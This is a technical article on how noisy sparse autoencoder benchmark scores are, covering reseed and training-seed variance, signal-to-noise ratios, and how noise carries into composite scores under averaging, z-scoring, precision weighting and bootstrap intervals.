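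Scores also vary with the training seed (training-seed noise), because two SAEs with identical settings but different seeds start from different random weights and learn different dictionaries. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that SAEs trained with different seeds share only about 30% of their features. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes runs with little compute in which reconstruction seemed to have converged, yet the similarity between learned directions stayed within 1.5% of the value for random dictionaries. Longer training increased the similarity.

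Scores also vary between checkpoints, the versions of an SAE saved during one training run, so stopping slightly earlier or later changes the result. The choice of datasets can have a larger effect. On SCR with ten latents, the 16k Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.287 in the full configuration and 0.208 in the audit's reduced one, which keeps one of the two datasets. That difference is about nine times the SAE's reseed noise. Automated interpretability scores also depend on which language model describes the latents, which one judges the descriptions, and what text both of them see.

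Karvonen and colleagues required the SAEBench metrics to be deterministic, meaning that the same SAE and settings always give the same score. A fixed seed achieves this and makes published results easier to check. But the score is still one draw from the range that different seeds could produce. The public SAEBench results give the 16k SAE a score of 0.025 on TPP with ten latents, while the mean of Chanin's five reseeds is 0.037. Someone who repeated the evaluation with the original seed would get 0.025 again and might take that as confirmation.

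### Five runs on each of four SAEs

To measure reseed noise, Chanin evaluated four public SAEs five times each. Two are the 65k and 16k Gemma Scope SAEs from the earlier comparison. The other two are for GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B and have about 32,000 latents each. Each run used a different seed and recomputed the model's activations. RAVEL ran only on the Gemma SAEs because its datasets are specific to Gemma-2-2B.

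The table below gives the results for the 65k SAE. The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The sixth column, explained below, gives the smallest trustworthy gap between two single runs.

| Metric | Mean | Standard deviation | CV | CV across the SAEs tested | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.1–0.4% | 0.004 |
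| sae-probes, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.2–0.3% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.2–0.4% | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.3% | 0.3–0.4% | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.4–0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.4–1.2% | 0.035 |
| RAVEL, isolation only | 0.736 | 0.018 | 2.5% | 1.4–2.5% | 0.07 |
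| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 2.8% | 1.2–2.8% | 0.075 |
| TPP, 500 latents | 0.345 | 0.010 | 2.8% | 1.6–2.9% | 0.039 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 3.0–4.6% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 2.8–27% | 0.086 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 6–23% | 0.083 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.025 | 0.010 | 39% | 14–39% | 0.04 |

Here sae-probes is the larger version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets.

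The CVs differ by a factor of about 200, but much of this comes from dividing by the mean. The standard deviations in the table range only from 0.001 to 0.022. TPP has the same standard deviation, 0.010, with 10 latents and with 500, but its mean rises from 0.025 to 0.345, so its CV falls from 39% to 2.8%. As a mean approaches zero, the CV grows without limit even if the noise stays constant.

A CV also depends on where a metric has its zero. Sparse probing has a CV of only 0.3%, but an SAE with random weights already scores about 0.74 on it. Only the remaining 0.11 or so reflects what the SAE has learned, and the noise is about 3% of that. (This figure is rough because the random SAE's score comes from the reduced configuration.) CVs therefore can't be used to compare metrics with different floors. TPP with ten latents has a floor near zero, so its high CV does mean that a typical rerun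 changes the score by a large part of what the metric measures.

The RAVEL score is much less noisy than its two components, cause and isolation, which have standard deviations of 0.019 and 0.018. If their errors were independent, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but the RAVEL score's is only 0.001. A rerun that raises cause must therefore lower isolation by almost the same amount. This would happen if some runs ended up with a stronger edit, which changes both the target attribute and the other attributes more often.

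For automated interpretability, Chanin also ran a version that describes the same 1,000 latents every time. This reduced the standard deviation on the 65k SAE from 0.004 to 0.002, which suggests that the choice of latents caused most of the noise there and the language models caused the rest. It made little or no difference on the other three SAEs.

More datasets seem to reduce the noise in probing. With one latent, the standard deviation on the 65k SAE is 0.009 for the original metric, which uses five datasets, and 0.001 for sae-probes, which uses 113. If the datasets were independent, the larger number should reduce the standard deviation by a factor of only $\sqrt{113/5} \approx 4.8$, so it probably isn't the only cause. sae-probes also uses cross-validation to choose how strongly to regularize each classifier, and Chanin credits both changes. The difference is smaller with five latents,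 where the standard deviations are 0.003 and 0.002.

### How large a gap has to be

Suppose a researcher evaluates two SAEs once each and gets scores $x_A$ and $x_B$. If the runs are independent and each score has noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the variances add:

$$\operatorname{Var}(x_A - x_B) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$$

The difference therefore has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$. If $\sigma$ were known exactly, two equally good SAEs would differ by more than $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2} \approx 2.77\,\sigma$ only 5% of the time. In practice there is only an estimate $s$ from five runs, and it may be too low. The t-distribution allows for this. With five runs it has four degrees of freedom, and the multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.776:

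$$|\Delta|^* = t_{0.025,\,4}\; s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

The minimum reliable difference between single runs is 0.086 for SCR with 500 latents, so a lead of 0.05 from one run of each SAE is not good evidence that the leader is better. For TPP with ten latents, it is about 0.04, which is larger than the 65k SAE's score.

Averaging several runs lowers the threshold. With $S$ runs of each SAE, the formula becomes

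$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\sqrt{2/S},$$

where $s$ now pools the spread of both SAEs' runs. Three runs each give $2.776 \times 0.816\,s \approx 2.27\,s$, and five runs each give $2.306 \times 0.632\,s \approx 1.46\,s$. Chanin's text rounds these to $1.6\,s$ and $1.0\,s$, which match the formula only if one leaves out the $\sqrt{2}$. Anyone who used the rounded values would set the threshold about 30% too low.

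We can use the formula to check the two Gemma Scope SAEs from the previous section because each has five runs. We calculated the thresholds here from the published standard deviations.

| Metric | Leader | Gap between the means | Minimum reliable difference, five runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | 65k | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| Automated interpretability | 65k | 0.019 | 0.005 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 16k | 0.113 | 0.012 |
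| SCR, 500 latents | 65k | 0.049 | 0.044 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 16k | 0.012 | 0.019 |

In the first three rows, the 65k SAE scores higher on two metrics and lower on the third, and noise doesn't explain this disagreement. The lead on SCR with 500 latents barely passes the threshold. About one comparison in twenty passes by chance even when two SAEs are equal, and the audit lists 25 scores for this pair, so one such result is weak evidence. For TPP with ten latents, a gap of 0.012 would reach the threshold only after about ten runs of each SAE.

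These thresholds are uncertain. With five runs, the true standard deviation could plausibly be 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The standard deviation also varies between SAEs. Chanin estimates that it varies by up to about a factor of two, but the published figures for SCR with 500 latents range from 0.007 on the Llama SAE to 0.060 on the GPT-2 SAE. Measuring the noise on the SAEs being compared is safer than copying a threshold from the table.

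The formula could, however, be too strict for researchers who use the same seed for both SAEs. If both are evaluated on the same texts with the same split into training and test data, an unusually easy test set raises both scores, and some of the error cancels in the difference. If the two errors have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$ instead of $2\sigma^2$. But Chanin does not report this correlation, and a shared seed probably does little to reduce the error from randomly sampling latents, because latent 500 in one SAE is unrelated to latent 500 in another.

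Repeated runs are affordable but take many hours. The 20 rounds of evaluation took about 40 hours on an H100, a data-center graphics processor, and cost about $30 in language model fees. At about two hours per round, five rounds for one SAE take about ten hours, whereas training an SAE on 300 million tokens, as in one part of the audit, takes only about three hours.

### Telling different designs apart

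A metric that gives nearly the same score on every rerun is still of little use if all SAEs score alike on it. Chanin therefore trained four deliberately different SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, each with 32,768 latents, on 1.5 billion tokens each. Two were BatchTopK SAEs, which keep only the strongest latent activations in each batch, an average of 50 per token in one SAE and 100 in the other. The other two, with the same two settings, were Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones and train each to reconstruct the model's activations on its own.

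Each SAE went through the benchmark at 28 points in its training. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) then compares two spreads:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the four SAEs' mean scores}}{\text{standard deviation around the trend within one training run}}$$

The trend is a fitted curve, so steady improvement during training does not count as noise. Reconstruction error has a signal-to-noise ratio of 14.2. The ratio is 5.4 to 6.6 for the sae-probes scores, 1.8 for automated interpretability, and 1.0 and 0.7 for the cause and isolation parts of RAVEL.

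Chanin compares picking a winner from one checkpoint to a coin flip when a metric's SNR is 2 or less, which seems a bit harsh. If two SAEs have true scores one between-SAE standard deviation apart, and the noise is normal and independent, a single checkpoint of each gives the right order about 76% of the time at an SNR of 1 and 90% at 1.8. Picking the best of four SAEs with close scores is harder.

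Reseed noise and SNR can rank metrics in opposite orders. Automated interpretability has a CV of only 0.5%, but its SNR is low because the four SAEs score so similarly on it. SCR with ten latents has a higher CV, 4.4%, but its SNR is at least 3.5 because the SAEs' scores differ widely. A researcher who chose between the two by reseed noise alone would pick automated interpretability, which separates these SAEs less well.

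A high SNR doesn't mean that better SAEs get higher scores, though. On both BatchTopK SAEs, the SCR score with ten latents fell as training went on. For the one with 50 active latents it fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the period measured, which is roughly three times the minimum reliable difference. With 50 or more latents switched off, TPP fell during training on all four SAEs. The SNR calculation removes these trends before measuring the noise, so it cannot detect them. (In tests against known features, SCR and TPP have further problems.)

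### Telling similar SAEs apart

Most research on SAEs compares small changes to one design. Chanin tested this case with four variants of a Matryoshka SAE that differ only in the number of smaller dictionaries sampled at each training step, from one to four. Each variant was run with three seeds, for a total of 12 SAEs trained on 300 million tokens each. Nine checkpoints per SAE remained after a warm-up period, which gives 108 values per score.

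The variance of these values has three parts. $V_{\text{variant}}$ is the variance of the four variants' averages. $V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between training seeds of the same variant, and $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ is the variance within one training run. The variant's share is

$$\frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}.$$

The next table gives these shares for some of the 34 scores, alongside the SNRs from the four different designs.

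| Score | SNR, different designs | Share: variant | Share: training seed | Share: checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 8.4 | 16% | 12% | 72% |
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 5.4–6.6 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 4.2 | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| SCR, 10 latents | 3.5–3.9 | 9% | 45% | 46% |
| RAVEL | 2.6 | 25% | 26% | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 | 16% | 11% | 72% |
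| TPP, 10 latents | 1.1–1.6 | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| RAVEL, cause only | 1.0 | 2% | 17% | 81% |

Even a useless score would show some difference between variants by chance. Chanin simulated 5,000 experiments of the same size on pure noise, and the variant's share exceeded 5% in about 21% of them, 10% in about 2%, and 20% in fewer than one in a thousand. The audit therefore treats a share above 20% as reliable. Only 7 of the 34 scores exceed 20%: three reconstruction measures, the fraction of latents that are alive, sae-probes with one and with five latents, and RAVEL. About a dozen fall between 10% and 20%, which Chanin counts as weak evidence.

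The simulation assumes that all 108 values are independent, which is questionable because checkpoints from one training run share the effects of its seed. Even if the variants were equally good, the average of three runs would contain a third of the training-seed variance. For a score with large training-seed noise and little variation between checkpoints, this alone would give the variant a share of about 25%.

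A stricter test compares $V_{\text{variant}}$ with a third of $V_{\text{seed}}$. With four variants and three seeds, the ratio has to exceed about 4.1 to be significant at the 5% level. The published shares give a ratio of about 10 for sae-probes with one latent but only 2.9 for RAVEL, which would drop off the list. KL divergence, a measure of how much the reconstruction changes the model's predictions, would join the list with a ratio of 9. Rank correlations in the audit also support these changes. The three training seeds rank the four variants almost identically on KL divergence, with an average correlation of 0.87, but on RAVEL the average is only 0.20. The exact list of seven is therefore doubtful, although most scores do not reliably distinguish these SAEs under either test.

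On SCR and TPP with ten latents, each of the three training seeds puts a different variant first. Chanin points out that random rankings would produce three different winners 38% of the time, so this disagreement is weak evidence against the metrics. The seeds' agreement on the entire order of the variants for reconstruction error is more informative.

Training-seed noise also casts some doubt on the earlier SNRs. Sparse probing with one latent has a respectable SNR of 4.2 on the four different designs, but among the Matryoshka variants 71% of its variance comes from the training seed. Chanin trained each of the four designs only once, so some of the difference between their scores may come from the seed. The audit argues that these designs differ enough for a single seed to suffice, which is plausible for reconstruction error but less so for sparse probing. All of these SAEs also come from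 one layer of one language model, and the Matryoshka variants may not have fully converged after 300 million tokens.

Someone choosing between two finished SAEs only has to account for reseed noise. A paper that claims one training method is better than another needs several SAEs per method, and repeated evaluations of a single SAE can't replace them.

### Changing the pipeline for automated interpretability

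Chanin's figure of 0.5% for automated interpretability describes what happens when only the seed changes. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed other parts of the process. They used SAEs for two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, and scored descriptions of roughly 250 latents in most conditions. There were four scoring methods:

- Simulation: a language model predicts how strongly the latent fires, and the score is the correlation with its real activity.
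- Detection: the model picks out the texts that activate the latent, much as in SAEBench.
- Fuzzing: the model checks whether the marked words in a text are the ones that activate the latent.
- Purity: the score measures whether the texts that activate the latent most strongly are also the ones that fit the description.

van der Ben and colleagues then varied one thing at a time: the source of the texts (four corpora), the random draw of example texts (five draws), the model that writes the descriptions (two models), and the wording of a description (the original and three paraphrases). For each, they calculated the intraclass correlation:

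$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

The numerator is the variance between latents, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one latent's scores when the condition changes. An ICC of 1 means every latent keeps its score. An ICC near 0, or slightly below it, means the differences between latents don't persist when the condition changes. Van der Ben and colleagues call values under 0.5 poor. Each cell lists the value for Pythia first, then Apertus.

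| What changes | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Describing model | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Rewording a description has little effect on any score except fuzzing, but drawing different examples changes almost all the scores. For one latent in Pythia, all five draws of examples led to nearly the same description, about algebraic equations and variables. The simulation score still ranged from −0.18 to 0.73, while the detection score was 0.65 every time.

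Some of the low ICCs have causes other than noise. The correct score for a latent that responds to legal language may differ between computer code and web pages. As van der Ben and colleagues note, this doesn't explain why scores also disagree between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text. An ICC can also be low because the latents hardly differ, even if the noise is modest. Detection uses ten texts that activate the latent and ten that do not, so one wrong answer changes the score by 0.05. In the draw experiment, the standard deviation across latents was only about 0.05.

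Average simulation scores varied across the five draws by much more than sampling error would explain. On Pythia, the averages over all latents were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52, 0.08 and −0.12, but differences between random examples should nearly average out over more than 200 latents, leaving an error of about 0.02. On Apertus, the averages were similar and the draws ranked in the same order, at 0.15, 0.21, 0.46, 0.09 and −0.13. Something about each draw, which the study doesn't identify, must have shifted the scores of all the latents together. Such a shift would cancel out when comparing two SAEs on the same draw, so the ICCs for simulation probably overstate the problem for that use. However, a common shift can't explain why the ten latents with the highest simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the top ten on another no more than chance would predict.

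Van der Ben and colleagues' main result compares these effects with that of the SAE's design, using a BatchTopK, a Matryoshka and a standard SAE for each model. The design accounted for at most 3% of the variance in seven of the eight combinations of model and scoring method, and the four pipeline choices accounted for nearly all the rest. In simulation on Pythia, a typical case, the draw accounted for 50%, the corpus for 38% and the design for 2%. The exception was detection on Apertus, where the design accounted for 15%, more than the describing model (9%) or the wording (13%).

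The comparison of designs is the weaker half of this study. It has only one SAE per design and model, so the effect of the design can't be separated from training-seed noise. The Apertus SAEs also differ greatly in sparsity. The published figures imply about 4,000 active latents per token for the standard SAE and about 160 for the BatchTopK one. Van der Ben and colleagues call all the differences between designs on Apertus small, but by their means and standard deviations, the BatchTopK SAE scores about 0.7 standard deviations higher than the Matryoshka one on detection. They used one judging model throughout and say that the results may not extend to other judges, layers or designs.

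These results are compatible with Chanin's much smaller reseed noise because SAEBench averages over 1,000 latents. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.15, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.003 to 0.005, which is close to what the audit measured. Two SAEs that go through the same pipeline are therefore comparable to within about 0.016 on this metric. Scores from different papers may not be comparable that closely, because changing only the corpus moved the average detection score on Pythia from 0.655 to 0.688, about twice that margin.

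## What unequal noise does to a combined score

A composite score includes noise from every metric in it. Some of that noise averages out, and how much depends on the weights and on whether the metrics err in the same direction on the same run.

### How errors add up

Write each measured score as a true value plus an error with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. The error of a weighted sum $C=\sum_i w_i x_i$ is then the weighted sum of the errors, and its variance is

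$$\operatorname{Var}(C) = \sum_i w_i^2\sigma_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\,\rho_{ij}\,\sigma_i\sigma_j .$$

Here $\rho_{ij}$ is the correlation between the errors of two metrics over repeated runs. It does not measure whether the metrics agree on which SAEs are good. The second sum is zero if the errors are independent, positive if they tend to go the same way, and negative if they tend to go opposite ways.

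The two Gemma Scope SAEs have already been compared on the plain average of RAVEL, automated interpretability and SCR with ten latents. For the 65k SAE, the standard deviations of these metrics are 0.001, 0.004 and 0.008, respectively. If the errors are independent, the average has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.001^2+0.004^2+0.008^2}\,/\,3 = 0.003$. SCR accounts for 79% of the variance because the standard deviations are squared before they are added. The 16k SAE's average has a standard deviation of 0.0033, and its lead of 0.028 is about six times the standard deviation of the difference. Changing the normalization reverses the ranking, but rerunning the tests would almost never do so.

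The errors in SCR, TPP and sparse probing may not be independent, because all three use the same collection of biographies and an unusual sample could push them all up or down together. On the 65k SAE, the average of SCR and TPP with ten latents has a standard deviation of 0.0064 if their errors are independent and 0.009 if they are perfectly correlated.

In a geometric mean, relative errors matter instead. If errors are independent, its coefficient of variation (CV) is, to a first approximation, $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2\,\mathrm{CV}_i^2}$. On the 65k SAE, the CV is 0.3% for sparse probing with five latents, 0.5% for automated interpretability and 39% for TPP with ten latents. The geometric mean of the three has a CV of about 13%, compared with only 0.7% for their arithmetic mean. A metric with scores close to zero can therefore make a geometric mean very noisy even if it adds little noise to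 an arithmetic mean.

### Why z-scores can make noise worse

If the SAEs' true scores on a metric have variance $\tau^2$ and each measurement adds noise with variance $\sigma^2$, the observed scores have a variance of about $\tau^2+\sigma^2$. A z-score divides by the square root of this total. If the SAEs don't differ on the metric, the observed spread is all noise, and dividing by it gives the noise a standard deviation of 1, the same as the scores on an informative metric. With equal weights, the noise then affects the combined score as much as an informative metric does.

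TPP with ten latents comes close to this on the two Gemma Scope SAEs. The 16k SAE leads by 0.012, which is too little to distinguish from chance with five runs of each SAE. That lead barely affects a plain average, but z-scores or min-max scaling over two tools count it as one full vote, which turns the 65k SAE's earlier two-to-one win into a tie. With a single run of each SAE, TPP would favor the 65k SAE about a quarter of the time and give it a three-to-one win.

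Chanin's signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) show how large the effect can be in a composite of four metrics. Suppose we divide each metric by its true spread between SAEs, reverse reconstruction error so that higher is better, and average the four with equal weights. Each metric then has a signal of 1 and noise of 1/SNR.

| Metric | SNR | Noise after scaling | Share of the composite's noise variance |
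|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 | 0.07 | 0.2% |
| sae-probes | about 6 | 0.17 | 1% |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 | 0.56 | 13% |
| RAVEL, isolation only | 0.7 | 1.43 | 86% |

If the errors are independent, the composite's noise is $\sqrt{0.07^2+0.17^2+0.56^2+1.43^2}\,/\,4 \approx 0.39$ units. Its signal depends on how closely the metrics agree about the SAEs. With perfect agreement, the average keeps a spread of one unit, for an SNR of about 2.6. If the true scores on the four metrics are unrelated, they partly cancel, the spread falls to half a unit, and the SNR is about 1.3. Reconstruction error alone has an SNR of 14.2. Even with perfect agreement, the composite would need about 30 checkpoints with independent noise per SAE to separate the SAEs as well as reconstruction error does with one.

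Dropping isolation roughly doubles the SNR, to 5.1 with perfect agreement and 3.0 with none. An ordinary z-score also gives a slightly higher SNR than the scaling in this example. It divides by the observed spread, which includes noise, so it shrinks the noisiest metrics a little. Using it on single checkpoints gives an SNR of about 3.5 with perfect agreement and 1.8 with none.

Averages of language-model benchmarks have the same problem. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann et al., 2025) reports the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 30 benchmarks and their averages. This SNR is the gap between the best and worst models' scores divided by the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, after dividing both by the mean score. For models with a billion parameters, the average of all 30 benchmarks had an SNR of 10.0. Several single benchmarks had higher SNRs, including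 the quiz benchmark TriviaQA (27.9) and the science exam ARC Easy (21.0).

They also checked whether small models trained on 25 different text collections rank in the same order as large ones. Small and large models agreed on the order of 77.0% of pairs on the 30-benchmark average and 93.0% on ARC Easy. On TriviaQA, agreement was only 68.3% despite its high SNR, so a high SNR doesn't guarantee a reliable ranking.

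Reducing the noise in the individual benchmarks improved the average. Heineman and colleagues replaced right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure, the bits per byte that the model needs to encode the correct answer. The signal-to-noise ratio of the 30-benchmark average rose from 10.0 to 31.5, and agreement rose from 77.0% to 83.7% of pairs.

### Weighting by precision

The usual remedy for unequal noise is to give noisy measurements less weight. If several instruments read the same quantity in the same unit, with independent errors, the least noisy average uses weights proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$:

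$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(C) = \frac{1}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

If two thermometers have errors of 1 and 2 degrees, weighting them 80% and 20% gives an average with an error of 0.89 degrees, which is smaller than the better thermometer's error. Any weights that add up to one give the right temperature on average, so it makes sense to pick the ones that give the least noise.

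This justification fails when the metrics measure different things, because changing the weights then changes what the composite measures. On the 65k SAE, the standard deviation is 0.001 for sae-probes with one latent and 0.010 for TPP with ten latents. Inverse-variance weights are therefore 100 to 1, so a gain of 0.01 in probing accuracy offsets a loss of 1.00 on TPP. That ratio reflects how repeatable the two tests are, which users may not care about once both are repeatable enough. A metric that gave every SAE a score of 0.5 would have no noise and would therefore receive all the weight.

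The weights also depend on units. Recording TPP in percentage points multiplies its standard deviation by 100 and divides its weight by 10,000, so TPP has a hundredth of its former influence.

Dividing each metric by its true spread before weighting makes the weights independent of units and proportional to SNR squared. For the four metrics in the table, reconstruction error then gets 84% of the weight, sae-probes 15%, automated interpretability 1.3% and isolation 0.2%. The composite's SNR is 15.5 if the metrics agree perfectly and 13.2 if they are unrelated. Reconstruction error alone has an SNR of 14.2.

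Karvonen and colleagues regard the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE. In their results, Matryoshka SAEs do worse than BatchTopK SAEs on that trade-off but lead on five of the eight metrics at common L0 values. A composite that is 84% reconstruction error would mostly hide that lead, so precision weighting seems to me the wrong tool for SAEBench as a whole.

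Favoring the components with the highest signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) makes more sense within a single test. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, arguably measures general knowledge repeatedly. Heineman and colleagues ranked its subjects by SNR and found that the top 16 together had a higher SNR than the full exam. Small models' scores on this subset also predicted the order of large models more accurately, by 2.6 percentage points.

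Heineman and colleagues suggest that subjects with a low SNR may have bad questions, since ten of the 20 subjects with the most labelling errors were also among the 20 with the lowest SNR. We would expect about seven to overlap by chance, so this is weak evidence. A subject could also have a low SNR because the models are equally good at it, and a user who cares about that subject would want to keep it.

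Some composites give more weight to components with more spread. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rates 158 language-model benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement remains and how many capable models use them. It combines the three ratings with CRITIC, a method that gives more weight to components whose values vary widely and correlate little with the other components. Random noise can increase a component's weight in both ways. Here the weights were 33%, 36% and 32%, so the method made little difference compared with equal weighting.

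The index's measure of separation is more vulnerable to noise. It depends partly on the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range. If a benchmark's scores were random and evenly spread over a range, about 96% of pairs would differ by that much, compared with 91% for Humanity's Last Exam, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues rank first overall. A threshold based on the variation between repeated runs would avoid this problem because it would rise with the noise.

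### When errors cancel

Combining metrics can also remove noise, as RAVEL's mean of cause and isolation does. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) calls this mean the disentanglement score, $D$. Chanin's appendix on the metrics swaps two of the names and describes isolation as the combined score, but on the 65k SAE the published disentanglement score, 0.706, is the mean of cause (0.676) and isolation (0.736).

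The reruns of this SAE gave standard deviations of 0.019 for cause, 0.018 for isolation and only 0.001 for their mean. Solving the variance formula for the correlation gives

$$\rho = \frac{4\sigma_D^2-\sigma_{\text{cause}}^2-\sigma_{\text{iso}}^2}{2\,\sigma_{\text{cause}}\,\sigma_{\text{iso}}} = \frac{4-361-324}{684} \approx -1.00,$$

with the variances in millionths, so the errors cancel almost completely.

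How SAEBench picks latents probably explains this. Karvonen and colleagues train a mask that decides which latent values to copy from one city to another, whereas Huang and colleagues chose latents with a linear classifier. The mask is trained on 7,000 examples, half for cause and half for isolation. Copying more latents makes a stronger edit, which helps cause and hurts isolation, and training adjusts the mask toward the best balance. Near that balance, copying slightly more raises the cause score about as much as it lowers the isolation score. Runs that end with slightly different masks would then differ on both scores but hardly at all on their sum. This would also explain why the two standard deviations are so similar. The explanation is only approximate, because training optimizes a smooth loss rather than the scores themselves.

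The language model itself may cause part of the trade-off. Huang and colleagues point out that a model may not store two attributes separately, in which case no edit can score 1 on both cause and isolation. For instance, a city's country determines its continent, so it may be impossible to edit the model to place Paris in Japan while keeping it in Europe.

The 16k SAE shows the same pattern less clearly. Its standard deviations are 0.008 for cause, 0.011 for isolation and 0.003 for the mean, which implies a correlation of about −0.85. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation of the mean would be 0.007. But with only five runs, the 95% interval for this correlation runs from −0.99 to +0.13, whereas the interval for the 65k SAE is entirely below −0.9.

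The four SAEs that Chanin trained with different designs provide better confirmation. On these, cause has an SNR of 1.0 and isolation has an SNR of 0.7. If their noise were independent, no average with positive weights could have an SNR above $\sqrt{1.0^2+0.7^2} \approx 1.2$, even if the two metrics agreed perfectly. The disentanglement score has an SNR of 2.6, so the errors must cancel between training checkpoints as well as between reruns.

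In the earlier composite of four metrics, replacing isolation with the disentanglement score raises the SNR from 2.6 to 5.7 under perfect agreement. Averaging cause and isolation works well here because both come from the same edit and noise moves each run along the trade-off between them, so their errors tend to cancel. SAEBench's other metrics come from separate procedures, so there is little reason to expect the same of their errors. A user who needs strong edits regardless of side effects still has to look at cause alone and accept its noise.

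### Putting an interval on a composite

RAVEL suggests measuring a composite's noise by computing the composite separately for each run and taking the standard deviation $s$ of the results. This accounts for any tendency of the metrics' errors to add up or cancel, so there is no need to estimate every correlation. With five runs, the 95% interval is the mean plus or minus $2.776\,s/\sqrt{5} \approx 1.24\,s$. Each composite must use metric values from a single run, because mixing cause from one run with isolation from another would make the RAVEL score look about ten times as noisy as it is.

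An interval of this kind still covers only part of the uncertainty, because every run uses the same datasets. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the two parts for language models:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{data variance} + \text{prediction variance}$$

Prediction variance comes from a model answering the same question differently each time, and data variance comes from the choice of questions. Suppose two models answer 100 true-or-false questions and get 50 and 52 right, and each model gives the same answers every time. Rerunning the test would produce the same scores, but a new set of 100 questions of the same kind could easily reverse the order, since each model's score would vary with a standard deviation of about five.

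SCR has only two datasets. The 16k SAE scores 0.287 across both but 0.208 on one alone, so if both count equally, it must score about 0.37 on the other. The standard error of the mean of these two scores is 0.08, compared with reseed noise of 0.009. In the plain average of three metrics, this adds an uncertainty of about 0.026, almost as large as the 16k SAE's lead of 0.028. The lead could then shrink from six standard deviations to about one. This estimate is pessimistic, because a dataset that is easy for one SAE is probably easy for the other too, and that shared advantage cancels in the difference between their scores.

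Related test items also need to be grouped when estimating standard errors. The reading test DROP, for example, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and questions about the same passage tend to be similarly difficult. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) reports a standard error of 0.44 points when the questions are treated as independent and 1.34 when they are grouped by passage. SAEBench's 35 probing tasks likewise come from only five datasets.

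Miller considers resampling unnecessary for a simple mean, where a formula will do, but useful for more complicated estimates. A normalized composite of several metrics is one of these. The procedure, known as the bootstrap, could go as follows for two SAEs:

1. Draw as many datasets as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Use the same draw for both SAEs and for every metric that shares those datasets.
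2. Draw runs for each SAE in the same way, keeping all the metric values from one run together. If both SAEs used the same seeds, draw the same seeds for both.
3. Recompute the metrics, the normalization and the composites, and record the difference between the two SAEs.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

Each pass of the resampling loop should recompute the normalization, because the minimum, maximum and standard deviation are noisy too. Automated interpretability has no labelled datasets to resample, so one would resample latents instead.

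Using the same draw for both SAEs makes the comparison more precise. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, two models tested on different questions have to differ by about 11 percentage points before the difference is significant. Comparing them question by question lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging many answers to each question lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging nearby checkpoints can also make a comparison more precise. In a comparison of two training runs on a software engineering benchmark, averaging over five checkpoints raised the lead from 1.7 to 3.5 standard errors.

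The bootstrap cannot make up for a lack of datasets. With the two SCR datasets, each resample contains the first twice, the second twice, or one of each, and the bootstrap underestimates the standard error by about 30%. It is much better suited to sae-probes, which has 113 datasets.

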